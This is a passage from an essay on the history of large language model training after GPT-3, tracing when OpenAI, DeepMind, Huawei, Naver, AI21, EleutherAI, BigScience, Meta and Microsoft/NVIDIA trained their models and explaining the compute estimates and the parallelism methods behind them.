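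All ten researchers who wrote the January paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which has 31 authors. According to the GPT-3 paper's list of contributions, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish first predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, then used the scaling laws to help decide the model's size and data. Amodei, who designed and led the GPT-3 research, had also guided the work on the laws. Nobody had to persuade another department or a sceptical manager to act on the result. Baidu's researchers, by contrast, had ended by appealing to chip designers.

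Training large models also required an unusual kind of organisation. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a discussion among researchers, reports that one participant compared such projects to particle accelerator experiments because both need many people with different skills. At OpenAI, teams for clusters, low-level chip software, data and evaluation all worked on one model.

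OpenAI's access to compute was probably not exclusive. Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as *AI and Compute* had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program DeepMind built in 2017. Using that much on a language model was new. Measurements were only part of the basis for the decision, since Amodei and Sutskever already believed in scale. The GPT-3 paper names Sutskever as an early advocate of large generative models. A rival without that conviction could reasonably have judged the bet less attractive from the same evidence.

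### When OpenAI trained it

Brown and colleagues gave no training dates. Cottier estimates, with low confidence, that training ended around October 2019, and thinks OpenAI held the paper back for about four months. An OpenAI employee told Toby Shevlane, who studied how AI labs decide what to publish, that GPT-3 had existed long before the paper came out and that the company had delayed publication.

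The paper contains a few clues about the date. The web text runs up to 2019, and the team assembled it before the release of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, in November 2019. This fits Cottier's date, but it would also fit a run that ended around the new year. The team also used real articles from early 2020 to study whether people could recognise machine-written news, so some of the interval was spent on experiments rather than deliberate delay.

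The scaling laws also predated their publication. Kaplan and colleagues noted that they had finished their work before a paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues appeared. If they meant that paper's first version, from September 2019, they had their results about four months before publishing them. By Cottier's dating, OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 before it published the scaling law that had guided it. Some of the researchers who called the crossing point many orders of magnitude away would then have already helped to train a model a third of the way there.

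OpenAI's speed is therefore a poor standard for judging how quickly other labs responded. OpenAI acted on its own results while they were still private, and its staff could raise any doubts with the person who had run the experiment. A rival that read about the scaling law in January 2020 started at least a few months behind and had no large model to examine until May.

### How people received it

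OpenAI released GPT-3 with no blog post or publicity campaign. Gwern wrote that researchers showed remarkably little interest and that the announcement seemed to have "sunk almost without a trace". He admitted that he had been surprised himself, because results from other large models had made him suspect that the scaling curves were starting to bend and that going much past 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

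One of the first detailed criticisms came from the blogger nostalgebraist, who knew GPT-2 well and admired it. In a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", he argued that the results merely extended a familiar trend. He accepted that the loss was falling smoothly, but noted that on many tasks the scores had levelled off by 175 billion parameters or jumped about too much to show a trend. He expected that people with a real task would always do better to fine-tune a model, or train it further on examples of that task. He also argued that GPT-3 was already close to the point where OpenAI's own scaling laws contradicted each other.

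A reader replied that nostalgebraist was confusing how useful a result is with how much one can learn from it. The reader listed eight tasks on which small models made little or no steady progress but larger ones improved sharply, and suggested that other tasks might behave the same way at still larger sizes. The reader also complained that anyone can call a result unsurprising if they never wrote down a prediction. When nostalgebraist rechecked the graphs, he saw only noise in most of those jumps. Neither could settle the matter, because each model was a single point on the graph and nobody outside OpenAI could train another.

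In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger, again writing as nost (2021), explained that his earlier criticism was of the paper, not the model. On most tasks, he wrote, GPT-3 with examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the tests had revealed, or the extra size had helped very little, and he thought no amount of prompting could show which. His criticism shows how someone could accept the scaling law in full and still see no reason to pay for a larger model.

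In June 2020 OpenAI began giving selected users access to GPT-3 through an API, an online service that their own programs could send text to. Search interest in the model stayed low until mid-July, then surged as these users posted examples of what it could do. Because of this lag, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the unveiling of GPT-3 to July. In December the machine learning conference NeurIPS gave Brown and colleagues an award for an outstanding paper.

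The demonstrations behind the July surge contained new information, even though the paper had been public for seven weeks and the model had not changed. Gwern, who tried GPT-3 extensively, thought that nothing in its scores on the standard tests would have led a reader to expect the range of things it could write. A research director who was unmoved by the paper in May but changed course after using the model in July may have been responding sensibly to better evidence rather than to hype.

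## DeepMind: Gopher, trained in 2020 and published a year later

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, announced Gopher on 8 December 2021 in the post *Language modelling at scale*, by Rae, Irving and Weidinger. Several rivals had already announced very large language models, so DeepMind looked like a latecomer. But it had finished training Gopher a year earlier.

### Dating the run

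*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) reports, in an appendix on computing and energy use, that DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours (38 days) in November and December 2020, in a Google data centre in Georgia. An unbroken run would therefore have ended between about 9 and 31 December. The team had collected the web pages and code for its training data only in November, so training must have begun almost as soon as the text was ready.

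| Starting point | Training lag | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu study, December 2017 | 3 years | 4 years |
| OpenAI scaling laws, January 2020 | 11 months | 22 months |
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | 7 months | 18 months |
| Surge of public interest in GPT-3, July 2020 | 5 months | 17 months |

DeepMind announced Gopher 18 months after the GPT-3 paper, but the training run had ended within the first seven months. Much of the work of gathering and cleaning the text, which took several months of 2020, also fell in that period. DeepMind therefore probably decided to build a model of roughly this kind within a few months of the GPT-3 paper, if not before it.

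Ordering the labs' models by training date instead of publication date also changes where Gopher falls. Rae and colleagues compare Gopher with Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21, and Megatron-Turing, from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Those companies announced their models in 2021, after DeepMind had trained Gopher.

### What DeepMind built

Gopher is a dense Transformer with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate that its training took about 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-3's. Rae and colleagues give a higher figure, 6.31 × 10²³ FLOP, which includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. Training used 4,096 TPUv3 chips, which Google designed for neural networks, for a total of 3.8 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $7.5 million.

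Gopher's parameters, and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each one, took up 2.5 terabytes of memory. Each processor core had only 16 gigabytes, so the team had to spread a single copy of the model over at least 160 cores.

DeepMind trained Gopher on the same number of tokens as OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and spent the extra compute on a bigger model. Its text collection, MassiveText, held 2.35 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as it used. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, found that a smaller model trained on more text would have been a better use of the compute.

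Some difficulties appeared only as the models grew. The team tried a training algorithm that needed less memory, which worked well on a model with 1.4 billion parameters but became unstable at 7.1 billion. They also stored Gopher's parameters in a compact number format and discovered afterwards that many adjustments had been too small for the format to record, which had made the model worse. Training it again would have cost too much. Small-scale tests would not have revealed problems like these, which gives some support to labs that hesitated.

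### Where scale helped

Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks. For 124 of them, they could compare it with published results from other language models, and Gopher beat the best result on 100. The table shows some of the scores, as percentages of questions answered correctly. The human figures are estimates of expert performance, except for reading comprehension, where the figure is the highest score people could be expected to reach.

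| Test | Gopher | Best published language model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school US history | 79 | 53 | 95 |
| High-school reading comprehension | 72 | 48 | 94 |
| Medical genetics | 69 | 40 | 90 |
| College physics | 34 | 28 | 80 |
| Abstract algebra | 25 | 30 | 95 |
| High-school mathematics | 24 | 28 | 85 |

These tests are all multiple choice with four options, so Gopher did no better than guessing in the two mathematics subjects. It averaged 60% across the 57 exam subjects in the MMLU benchmark, compared with 44% for GPT-3.

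Size alone probably doesn't explain that lead. By the compute trend Brown and colleagues fitted, 1.8 times the compute should lower the loss by only about 3%. DeepMind had also put a lot of work into its data. In tests with models of 1.4 billion parameters, filtering out poor web pages and removing duplicates clearly improved the results, and the finished web collection outperformed two that other researchers had used.

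To isolate the effect of size, the team trained five smaller models, with 44 million to 7.1 billion parameters, on the same text for the same number of tokens. Gopher improved on the best of them by more than 25% on 79 of the 152 tasks and by a smaller amount on 57. On the other 16 it did no better or did worse. The largest gains came in medicine, science, the social sciences and the humanities, while mathematics and logical reasoning gained little. In fact-checking, the larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at telling false claims from ones the evidence could not settle. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that greater size added factual knowledge but not a deeper understanding of misinformation.

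On the reading test, the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 31%, just above chance, while Gopher scored 72%. Gopher was 39 times as large, and the team trained no models of intermediate size, so they could not tell whether the ability had grown steadily or appeared suddenly. By then, a system built from a 223-million-parameter model had already reached about 90% after training on that test. Similar comparisons had led nostalgebraist to call GPT-3's results disappointing.

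Rae and colleagues thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning, though they allowed that larger models might develop new reasoning abilities.

### Games, neuroscience and the lack of a target

DeepMind had built its reputation outside language research. On the day it announced Gopher, Kahn (2021) wrote in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* that the lab had done far less research on language than OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu or even Google.

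Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, traces this to its co-founder and head, Demis Hassabis. According to a blogger's post, *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, writing video games convinced Hassabis that hand-written rules could not produce powerful AI, so he took a doctorate in neuroscience to study how the brain produces intelligence. DeepMind then taught neural networks to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It later built systems that mastered Go and predicted the shapes of proteins. The reviewer says language models were never as central to strategy at DeepMind or Google as they were at OpenAI.

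Mallaby also writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's approach as brute-force engineering. Gwern concluded in 2020 that DeepMind did not believe in scaling.

Jonathan Godwin, who had worked at DeepMind, offers a more specific explanation in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay written after the success of ChatGPT. He points out that GPT-3 did not "solve" anything the way a program can solve Go. Nobody knew in advance how good a language model had to be to count as a success, and standard tests did not capture what it was like to use one. He also argues that a lab which judged itself by papers in elite journals was unlikely to spend heavily on a project with no clear route to publication. Reviewers at academic conferences often rejected work on large systems as "just engineering".

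Waiting was reasonable if nobody could say what a lower loss would be worth, and Godwin does say that in 2019 it was far from clear that better text prediction would produce such remarkable abilities. A preference for publishable work is closer to inertia, since it could lead a lab to turn down a good project without examining the evidence. Godwin was writing with hindsight, and he doesn't describe any occasion when DeepMind considered such a model and rejected it.

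DeepMind's caution about scale also outlasted its work on Gopher. Oriol Vinyals, who worked on the model, told Kahn that the company did not think language or scale was "the only way to go" and saw them as part of a broader portfolio. Gopher's poor results in mathematics gave that view some support at the time. Still, by late 2020 DeepMind evidently thought a large language model was worth building, even though it doubted that scale was enough for human-level intelligence.

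### What DeepMind could already afford

Lack of money does not explain the delay well. By OpenAI's estimate, DeepMind used about half as much compute on AlphaGo Zero in 2017 as GPT-3 later took. Gopher, trained three years after AlphaGo Zero and on newer chips, took three to four times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero did.

The comparison shows what DeepMind was willing to spend on a project it cared about, but it is weaker evidence of whether the company could have trained a GPT-3-class model in 2017. AlphaGo Zero used much of its compute to play games against itself, which many machines can do separately, whereas the chips training a very large language model must exchange results at every step. DeepMind divided Gopher among chips within groups of up to 1,024 and linked four such groups. Dozens of people worked on the training software, including three at Google who helped make it run efficiently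 on the chips.

DeepMind had access to that expertise through its connection with Google. Godwin says his former colleagues clearly had the technical ability and resources to build large language models. The most likely reasons DeepMind had not built one before 2020 are therefore its priorities and the time it took to write the software once those priorities changed.

### Geoffrey Irving's account

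The best evidence about when DeepMind's priorities changed comes from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019 and was later listed as the last author on the Gopher paper. He told Ben Cottier that people who worked on Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived. They wanted to use the models for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

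Irving described the purpose as "communication and recursion-based alignment schemes". The idea is that people will need to discuss what they want with an AI system and question its reasons, and that when a task is too hard for them to judge, they can supervise it by having AI systems break it into smaller parts. In one such scheme, debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. All of this requires systems that can follow a human argument. Rae and colleagues make the same case in their paper and call the development of safe AI "a central motivation" of their work.

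If Irving remembers correctly, the project was under way before GPT-3 appeared and perhaps before OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020. In that case, Gopher was only partly a response to GPT-3. The seven-month lag shows how quickly DeepMind enlarged or accelerated existing work, and a lab starting from nothing would have needed longer.

Irving's account also fits the possibility that a small group at DeepMind wanted large language models before the company as a whole would commit to one. But it is one person's recollection, and he does not say how large a model the group had planned or what resources it had before May 2020. Cottier notes that Irving did not make clear whether the push came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, from the paper or from the publicity that followed. Irving had left OpenAI around the time Cottier estimates GPT-3 finished training, so he may have known something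 about the work before outsiders did.

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's work by about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. By that estimate, DeepMind would have finished a similar model around mid-2021 without GPT-3. He admits he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's internal plans.

### The year between training and publication

DeepMind never released Gopher's weights, the trained values of its parameters. In the model's documentation, it listed its own researchers as the intended users and ruled out making the model public. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's vice president of research, told Kahn that selling Gopher was "not the focus right now". Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld the weights, the dataset and the training code to limit the spread of things that could cause harm without further alignment work.

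Irving's explanation does not cover the delay to the paper. Cottier infers that DeepMind held the paper back for the same reason, but he labels this speculation. He estimates that it could have appeared nine months earlier, around March 2021, assuming that testing and writing needed only three months. That assumption rests on his own sense of how long such work takes.

The paper suggests that some of the year went into research. Its 80 authors examined bias and toxic language, collected 1,400 human ratings of the model's conversation, and tried several ways of making large models more efficient to train and run. DeepMind published two companion papers. One sorted 21 ethical and social risks of language models into six groups, and the other described a much smaller model that looked up passages in a database as it generated text. DeepMind could have published a shorter paper before all this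 work was finished, but chose to wait.

Rae and colleagues reported that all of Gopher's evaluations took less than 1% of the compute used to train it, equivalent to about seven hours of the training run, so computing power for the tests was not the obstacle.

The secrecy made progress look slower than it was. In September 2021, 73 forecasters competing for prizes predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 57% by June 2022 and 63% by June 2023. Gopher, which scored 60%, had finished training nine months before those predictions.

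## Smaller and later entrants: Huawei, Naver, AI21, EleutherAI, BigScience and Meta

DeepMind trained Gopher within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but it had a head start on language models and could use Google's chips and engineers. Other organisations that set out to build a model like GPT-3 give a better idea of how long the work took. They ranged from a start-up and an independent collective to Meta, the owner of Facebook. The table counts months from May 2020.

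| Model | Lead developer | Parameters | End of training | Announcement | Training lag | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | 207 billion | By April 2021 | April 2021 | 11 months at most | 11 months |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | By May 2021 | May 2021 | 12 months at most | 12 months |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 | 178 billion | About June 2021 | August 2021 | About 12 months | 14 months |
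| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | January 2022 | May 2022 | 19 months | 23 months |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | January 2022 | February 2022 | 20 months | 20 months |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 | July 2022 | 25 months | 25 months |

The Jurassic-1 training date is Cottier's estimate, with a 90% interval from April to August 2021. Cottier warns that his project's database is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable.

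### PanGu-α and the trouble with parameter counts

Huawei built PanGu-α with Peking University, the company Recurrent AI and Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Chinese government sponsors. The model has 18% more parameters than GPT-3. Zeng, Ren and 36 colleagues (2021) wrote in *PanGu-α* that they wanted a large Chinese model because GPT-3 had learned mainly from English and few people could use it. The largest Chinese text collections they knew of held about 300 gigabytes, so they made their own by filtering 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes. They trained the model with Huawei's software on 2,048 of its Ascend 910 chips.

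Cottier puts the training data at only about 40 billion tokens, a number he read off the paper's graph of training loss. That gives

6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²² FLOP

or about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and half of what a GPT-3-class model requires. By this count, PanGu-α was a very large model that had barely started learning.

However, the paper's list of training settings implies ten times as much text. It gives 130,000 steps with 2,048 sequences each, then another 130,000 steps with 1,024 sequences each. Every sequence has 1,024 tokens, so the total is

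130,000 × (2,048 + 1,024) × 1,024 ≈ 409 billion tokens

Training on that much text would take 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.6 times GPT-3's compute. The paper's breakdown of the data also conflicts with Cottier's number. According to the breakdown, the model trained on 85% of a 176-billion-token collection of web pages, which alone comes to 150 billion tokens.

The model's performance fits the lower token count better. On web text held back for testing, its loss was about 4% lower than a 13-billion-parameter version's. The compute law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted predicts a drop of about 9% if the large model saw 40 billion tokens, and about 19% if it saw 409 billion. The large model had an advantage in this test because web pages made up 63% of its training mix and only 10% of the smaller model's. The settings may describe a planned run, with the team publishing before it was finished. Zeng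 and colleagues wrote that the loss was still falling at the end of training and that their models were "still under-trained".

Cottier is 90% confident that PanGu-α is clearly less capable than GPT-3. He is probably right, but Zeng and colleagues published benchmark scores only for their two smaller models, so nobody can check this directly. Models with the same parameter count can differ tenfold in compute, so parameter count is weak evidence of whether Huawei had matched OpenAI.

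Cottier's estimate that the model's training ended around October 2020 also looks too early, because the training text includes web pages from as late as December 2020. The final run therefore probably began in December or later, which leaves about four months before the paper appeared. That would put Huawei's training lag between 7 and 11 months.

### Naver, AI21 and the other models of 2021

Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, announced HyperCLOVA a year after the GPT-3 paper. It had introduced a new supercomputer in October 2020. If it used that machine for the model, it announced the result about seven months after it had the hardware.

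The compute for HyperCLOVA is as uncertain as PanGu-α's. A public database of large models lists 5.4 × 10²² FLOP without giving a source. Training the 204-billion-parameter model on all 560 billion tokens of Naver's text would have taken 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's total. Naver's researchers gave technical details only for smaller versions. The largest of these, in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), had 82 billion parameters. They trained it on 150 billion tokens, which works out to 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, below the GPT-3-class threshold. Training the full model on the same amount of text would have taken 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the threshold. Cottier gives even odds that the full model was at least as powerful as GPT-3.

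AI21 was a small start-up that had raised a reported $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1, so a training run costing a few million dollars was a large risk. Hoffmann and colleagues list the model as trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, almost exactly what GPT-3 used. AI21 could justify the expense by selling online access to the model, as OpenAI was already doing with GPT-3.

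Inspur, a large Chinese technology company, finished its 245-billion-parameter Yuan 1.0 around July 2021, using slightly more compute than GPT-3. Baidu, whose researchers had published the 2017 scaling study, finished the 260-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 Titan around September 2021 with computing support from Peng Cheng Laboratory.

### Groups that had to borrow their chips

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, formed to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at 20 billion parameters with GPT-NeoX-20B. Two people did most of the work on that model, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips for free. Cottier estimates the training compute at 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is about 30% of GPT-3's and just below the GPT-3-class threshold.

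Accounts differ on why EleutherAI went no further. Cottier blames limited access to GPUs. Sid Black, who contributed most to the model, told him that a lack of computing power held the team back more than a lack of talent. Stella Biderman, the other main contributor, said they were "quite compute-constrained" and could not spend as much on testing as on training. Training the model took roughly 220,000 chip-hours, with each chip running at about 117 trillion operations a second. At that speed, GPT-3's compute would have taken about 750,000 chip-hours.

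A member of the EleutherAI community disagrees with Cottier, saying that the group had enough compute and that some members did not want to speed up a race to build more powerful AI. Black and Biderman were closest to the work, so their account of a chip shortage deserves more weight, but other members may also have been reluctant. If some of them held back deliberately, the 20 months EleutherAI took are weak evidence of how fast a willing group could have moved.

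The AI company Hugging Face started BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, with French research agencies, which granted the project publicly funded computing time worth about $3.4 million. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a collection of public training records, lists the project's experiments with a 108-billion-parameter model in 2021, before the BLOOM run. *BLOOM* (2022) credits 28 people with engineering, but one of them, Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, told Cottier that the core engineering group was probably three people. A few experienced engineers could evidently train a model of this size once they had the chips.

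### OPT-175B, the best-documented run

Meta had the chips and the money, and its researchers explicitly set out to copy GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with the same number of parameters as GPT-3 and largely the same design. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the project's notes and full logbook, so outsiders can follow the training run in unusual detail.

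Cottier estimates that the project lasted 78 days, from its start to the finished model. According to the technical notes *OPT 175B*, training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 and used 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta used 992 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, each of which reached up to 147 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the computing alone would take

4.30 × 10²³ / (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 million seconds

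or 34 days. *OPT 175B* implies about 33 days, and the blog post *Lessons from OPT logbook* says 34 to 35. The run nevertheless took 63 days on the calendar, so the cluster did useful work for only a little over half of that time.

Hardware failures took up much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because of them, about once every two days, and estimate that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. After a manual stop, they ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 machines in two months.

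Training also became unstable. At times the loss rose sharply, and the team had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue with a lower learning rate, so that each step changed the parameters less. They also tried a simpler training algorithm partway through the run, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

The total compute suggests that Meta trained the model on some of its text more than once. Meta's dataset held about 180 billion tokens, but the team scheduled the learning rate over 300 billion. For 300 billion tokens, the usual approximation gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to GPT-3's compute. The higher reported total probably includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, as Gopher's did.

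Researchers at Tsinghua University in China worked at a similar pace a few months later. They secured chips for their 130-billion-parameter model, GLM-130B, on 26 April 2022, began training on 6 May and announced the model on 4 August. By 2022, then, a prepared team with a large cluster could train a model of this size in about three months.

### What the same project required in 2020

Cottier's estimates show how much cheaper the work had become since OpenAI did it.

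| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Cost of all computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

The durations are surprisingly close, but they don't reflect what each team already knew when its project began. Meta's researchers had already trained dense models of up to 13 billion parameters and sparse ones of up to 1.1 trillion. They started the OPT run only about two weeks into Cottier's 78 days, which a team new to such models could hardly have done.

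Better chips account for most of the fall in cost. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100, which has 40% of the A100's top speed and 32 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Training GPT-3 on 992 V100s, each sustaining 28 trillion operations a second, would have taken Meta 131 days without interruption, or about eight months with as much downtime as it actually had. A lab could have saved time by using several thousand chips, as DeepMind did, but it would have had to coordinate them and deal with more failures.

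Meta could also borrow far more from others. Its engineers took most of their settings from the GPT-3 paper and the starting values for the parameters from NVIDIA's free Megatron-LM software. That software also helped AI21, EleutherAI and BigScience. Part of Meta's training text came from the Pile, a collection EleutherAI had published. In May 2020 a rival had the GPT-3 paper and an early version of Megatron-LM, but NVIDIA and its collaborators did not publish their fuller account of how to train across thousands of chips until April 2021.

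OPT-175B may also have been an easier target than GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on most tasks when the prompt contained no examples, but scored lower on average when the prompt included them. Using examples in the prompt was GPT-3's main strength. Cottier first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication, but later said that on reflection he probably would not have.

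The 78 days are therefore a minimum for a team that already had the chips, software and experience. For a well-funded lab that had to prepare all of this after reading the GPT-3 paper, 7 to 12 months is more realistic. DeepMind took 7 months with work already under way, Naver announced its model after 12, and AI21 needed about 12 with a small fraction of the other two labs' money. These labs may have been unusually quick or lucky, and the count omits any that tried and failed. Even so, the time needed for the work can't alone explain a lag much longer than a year at a company with its own chips and experienced engineers.

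## Microsoft and NVIDIA: from Turing-NLG to Megatron-Turing

Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA had the chips to train large language models, and both were training models with billions of parameters before GPT-3 appeared. But their joint model, Megatron-Turing NLG, did not appear until October 2021. It had 530 billion parameters, more than any previous dense language model. In the meantime, Microsoft had also been funding OpenAI's large language models.

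### Two large models before GPT-3

*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, September 2019) described NVIDIA's software for training large Transformers. The team enlarged GPT-2's design to 8.3 billion parameters and trained the model on 512 V100 chips, which together sustained about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The training settings imply that the model processed 157 billion tokens and used 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a fortieth of GPT-3's compute. It raised the record on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, from 63% to 66.5%. The team's results improved steadily with model size.

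Microsoft followed in February 2020 with a 17-billion-parameter model. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* announcement reported that the model beat the best existing systems on many language tasks, and offered academics a demonstration. The model remained the largest dense language model until GPT-3. If it was trained on as much text as NVIDIA's model, it used about 5% of GPT-3's compute. It came out weeks after OpenAI's scaling laws, so Microsoft must have started work on it without them.

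Megatron-Turing came 20 months after Turing-NLG and 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Microsoft and NVIDIA gave no training dates, but the training text includes a January 2021 web snapshot, so the final run can't have started before then. It therefore started between about 10 and 17 months after the GPT-3 paper.

### Why the model does not fit on one chip

Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, calculated that training takes 20 bytes of memory for each parameter. Six bytes hold the parameter itself, in a short and a more precise format. Another six hold its gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust it. The last eight hold two running averages that the algorithm keeps. The total is

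530 billion × 20 bytes ≈ 10.6 terabytes

Just storing these numbers would take 133 of NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte A100s. By the same arithmetic, a 32-gigabyte V100 could train a model of at most 1.6 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2.

The chips must also store intermediate results until the backward pass uses them. For a full batch of 1,920 text sequences, these would take another 16.9 terabytes, even if the chips kept only the results at the boundaries between layers and recomputed the rest. Feeding the sequences through one at a time and adding up their gradients reduces this to 8.8 gigabytes.

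### Dividing the model among chips

The oldest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a copy of the whole model and processes a different part of the batch, and the copies then average their gradients. This works only if a copy fits in the memory of its chip or group. The number of copies is also limited, because each needs at least one sequence per batch and very large batches can make the model worse.

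Microsoft's contribution was ZeRO, a method that Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues introduced in their October 2019 paper *ZeRO*. In ordinary data parallelism, every chip stores the same parameters, gradients and running averages. ZeRO divides these among the chips, which send one another the pieces they need. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that existing hardware could hold a model of more than a trillion parameters this way. They also ran models of over 100 billion parameters on 400 chips, at about the same total speed as NVIDIA had reached with 512. Microsoft included ZeRO in DeepSpeed, a free software library that it released on the day it announced Turing-NLG. Corby Rosset, who worked on Turing-NLG, told ITPro that the model would not have been possible without ZeRO and DeepSpeed.

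Tensor parallelism, the method in Megatron-LM, splits the calculation inside each layer. One part of a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple curved function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. Two chips can share this if each takes half of A's columns and the matching half of B's rows:

output = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each chip works alone until the final addition. Splitting A by rows instead would force the chips to communicate before applying f, because applying f to a sum is not the same as applying f to each part and adding the results. Even with the better split, the chips must combine results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. This is fast between the eight chips in one server but slow between servers. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters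 Using Megatron-LM*, found that tensor parallelism alone worked well up to about 20 billion parameters, slightly more than Turing-NLG had, but broke down for larger models.

Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different servers, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line. The servers need to communicate much less, but the later stages sit idle while the line fills and the earlier ones while it empties. With p stages and m small batches, the idle time as a fraction of the useful time is

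(p − 1) / m

Narayanan and colleagues, from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft Research, combined these methods by using tensor parallelism within each server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism to add more copies of the model. They also gave each chip several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block, which shortened the idle periods and raised speed by up to 10%. The table compares their estimates for training on 300 billion tokens with those for ZeRO-3, the version of ZeRO that also divides the parameters.

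| Model size | A100 chips | ZeRO-3 alone | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 384 | 90 days | 84 days |
| 175 billion | 768 | 74 days | 43 days |
| 175 billion | 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days |
| 530 billion | 1,120 | 137 days | 80 days |
| 530 billion | 2,240 | 140 days | 42 days |

With ZeRO-3 alone, doubling the number of chips eventually saved no time, because the chips spent so long exchanging data. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledged that ZeRO-3 might do better combined with tensor parallelism, which they did not test. Still, a company with 768 A100s could have used ZeRO-3 alone to train a model of GPT-3's size in two and a half months. Their combined method mattered most to developers that wanted to train a much larger model or finish sooner.

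### The Megatron-Turing run

The final design used eight-way tensor parallelism and 35 pipeline stages of three layers each, so one copy of the model occupied 280 chips. The companies trained it on Selene, an NVIDIA supercomputer with 4,480 A100s. Smith and colleagues measured its training speed on parts of that machine.

| Chips | Copies of the model | Time per step | Speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | Share of top speed |
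|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,240 | 8 | 60.1 seconds | 126 | 40% |
| 2,800 | 10 | 50.2 seconds | 121 | 39% |
| 3,360 | 12 | 44.4 seconds | 113 | 36% |

Idle time in the pipeline explains much of the decline. With 8 copies, each receives 240 of the 1,920 sequences, and if it processes them one at a time, the idle time is 34/240, or 14% of the useful time. With 12 copies, each receives 160, and the idle time rises to 34/160, or 21%. The speeds also include calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. Excluding those, the chips ran at about 30% of their top speed at best. Narayanan and colleagues had reported 52%, counting the repeated work, for a model of the same shape on 2,520 chips.

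Smith and colleagues trained the model on 270 billion tokens, which gives

6 × 530 billion × 270 billion ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP

or 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. At the measured speeds, that takes between 35 and 48 days. On 2,240 chips it would use 2.6 million chip-hours, worth about $5 million at a hypothetical $2 an hour. The model had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but saw less text, a balance that, as Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, wasted much of the compute.

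Keeping the training stable was difficult. The model failed to learn when the team initialized its parameters with more widely spread random values. Higher learning rates also made training less stable, so the team chose a rate by extrapolating from those OpenAI had published for the GPT-3 family. They changed another setting to reduce sudden jumps in the loss, and increased the batch size from 32 sequences to 1,920 over the first 12 billion tokens. The loss fell from 3.15 nats after the first billion tokens to 1.85 at the end. That is higher than the 1.73 that OpenAI's trend gives for GPT-3, but the models were predicting different text.

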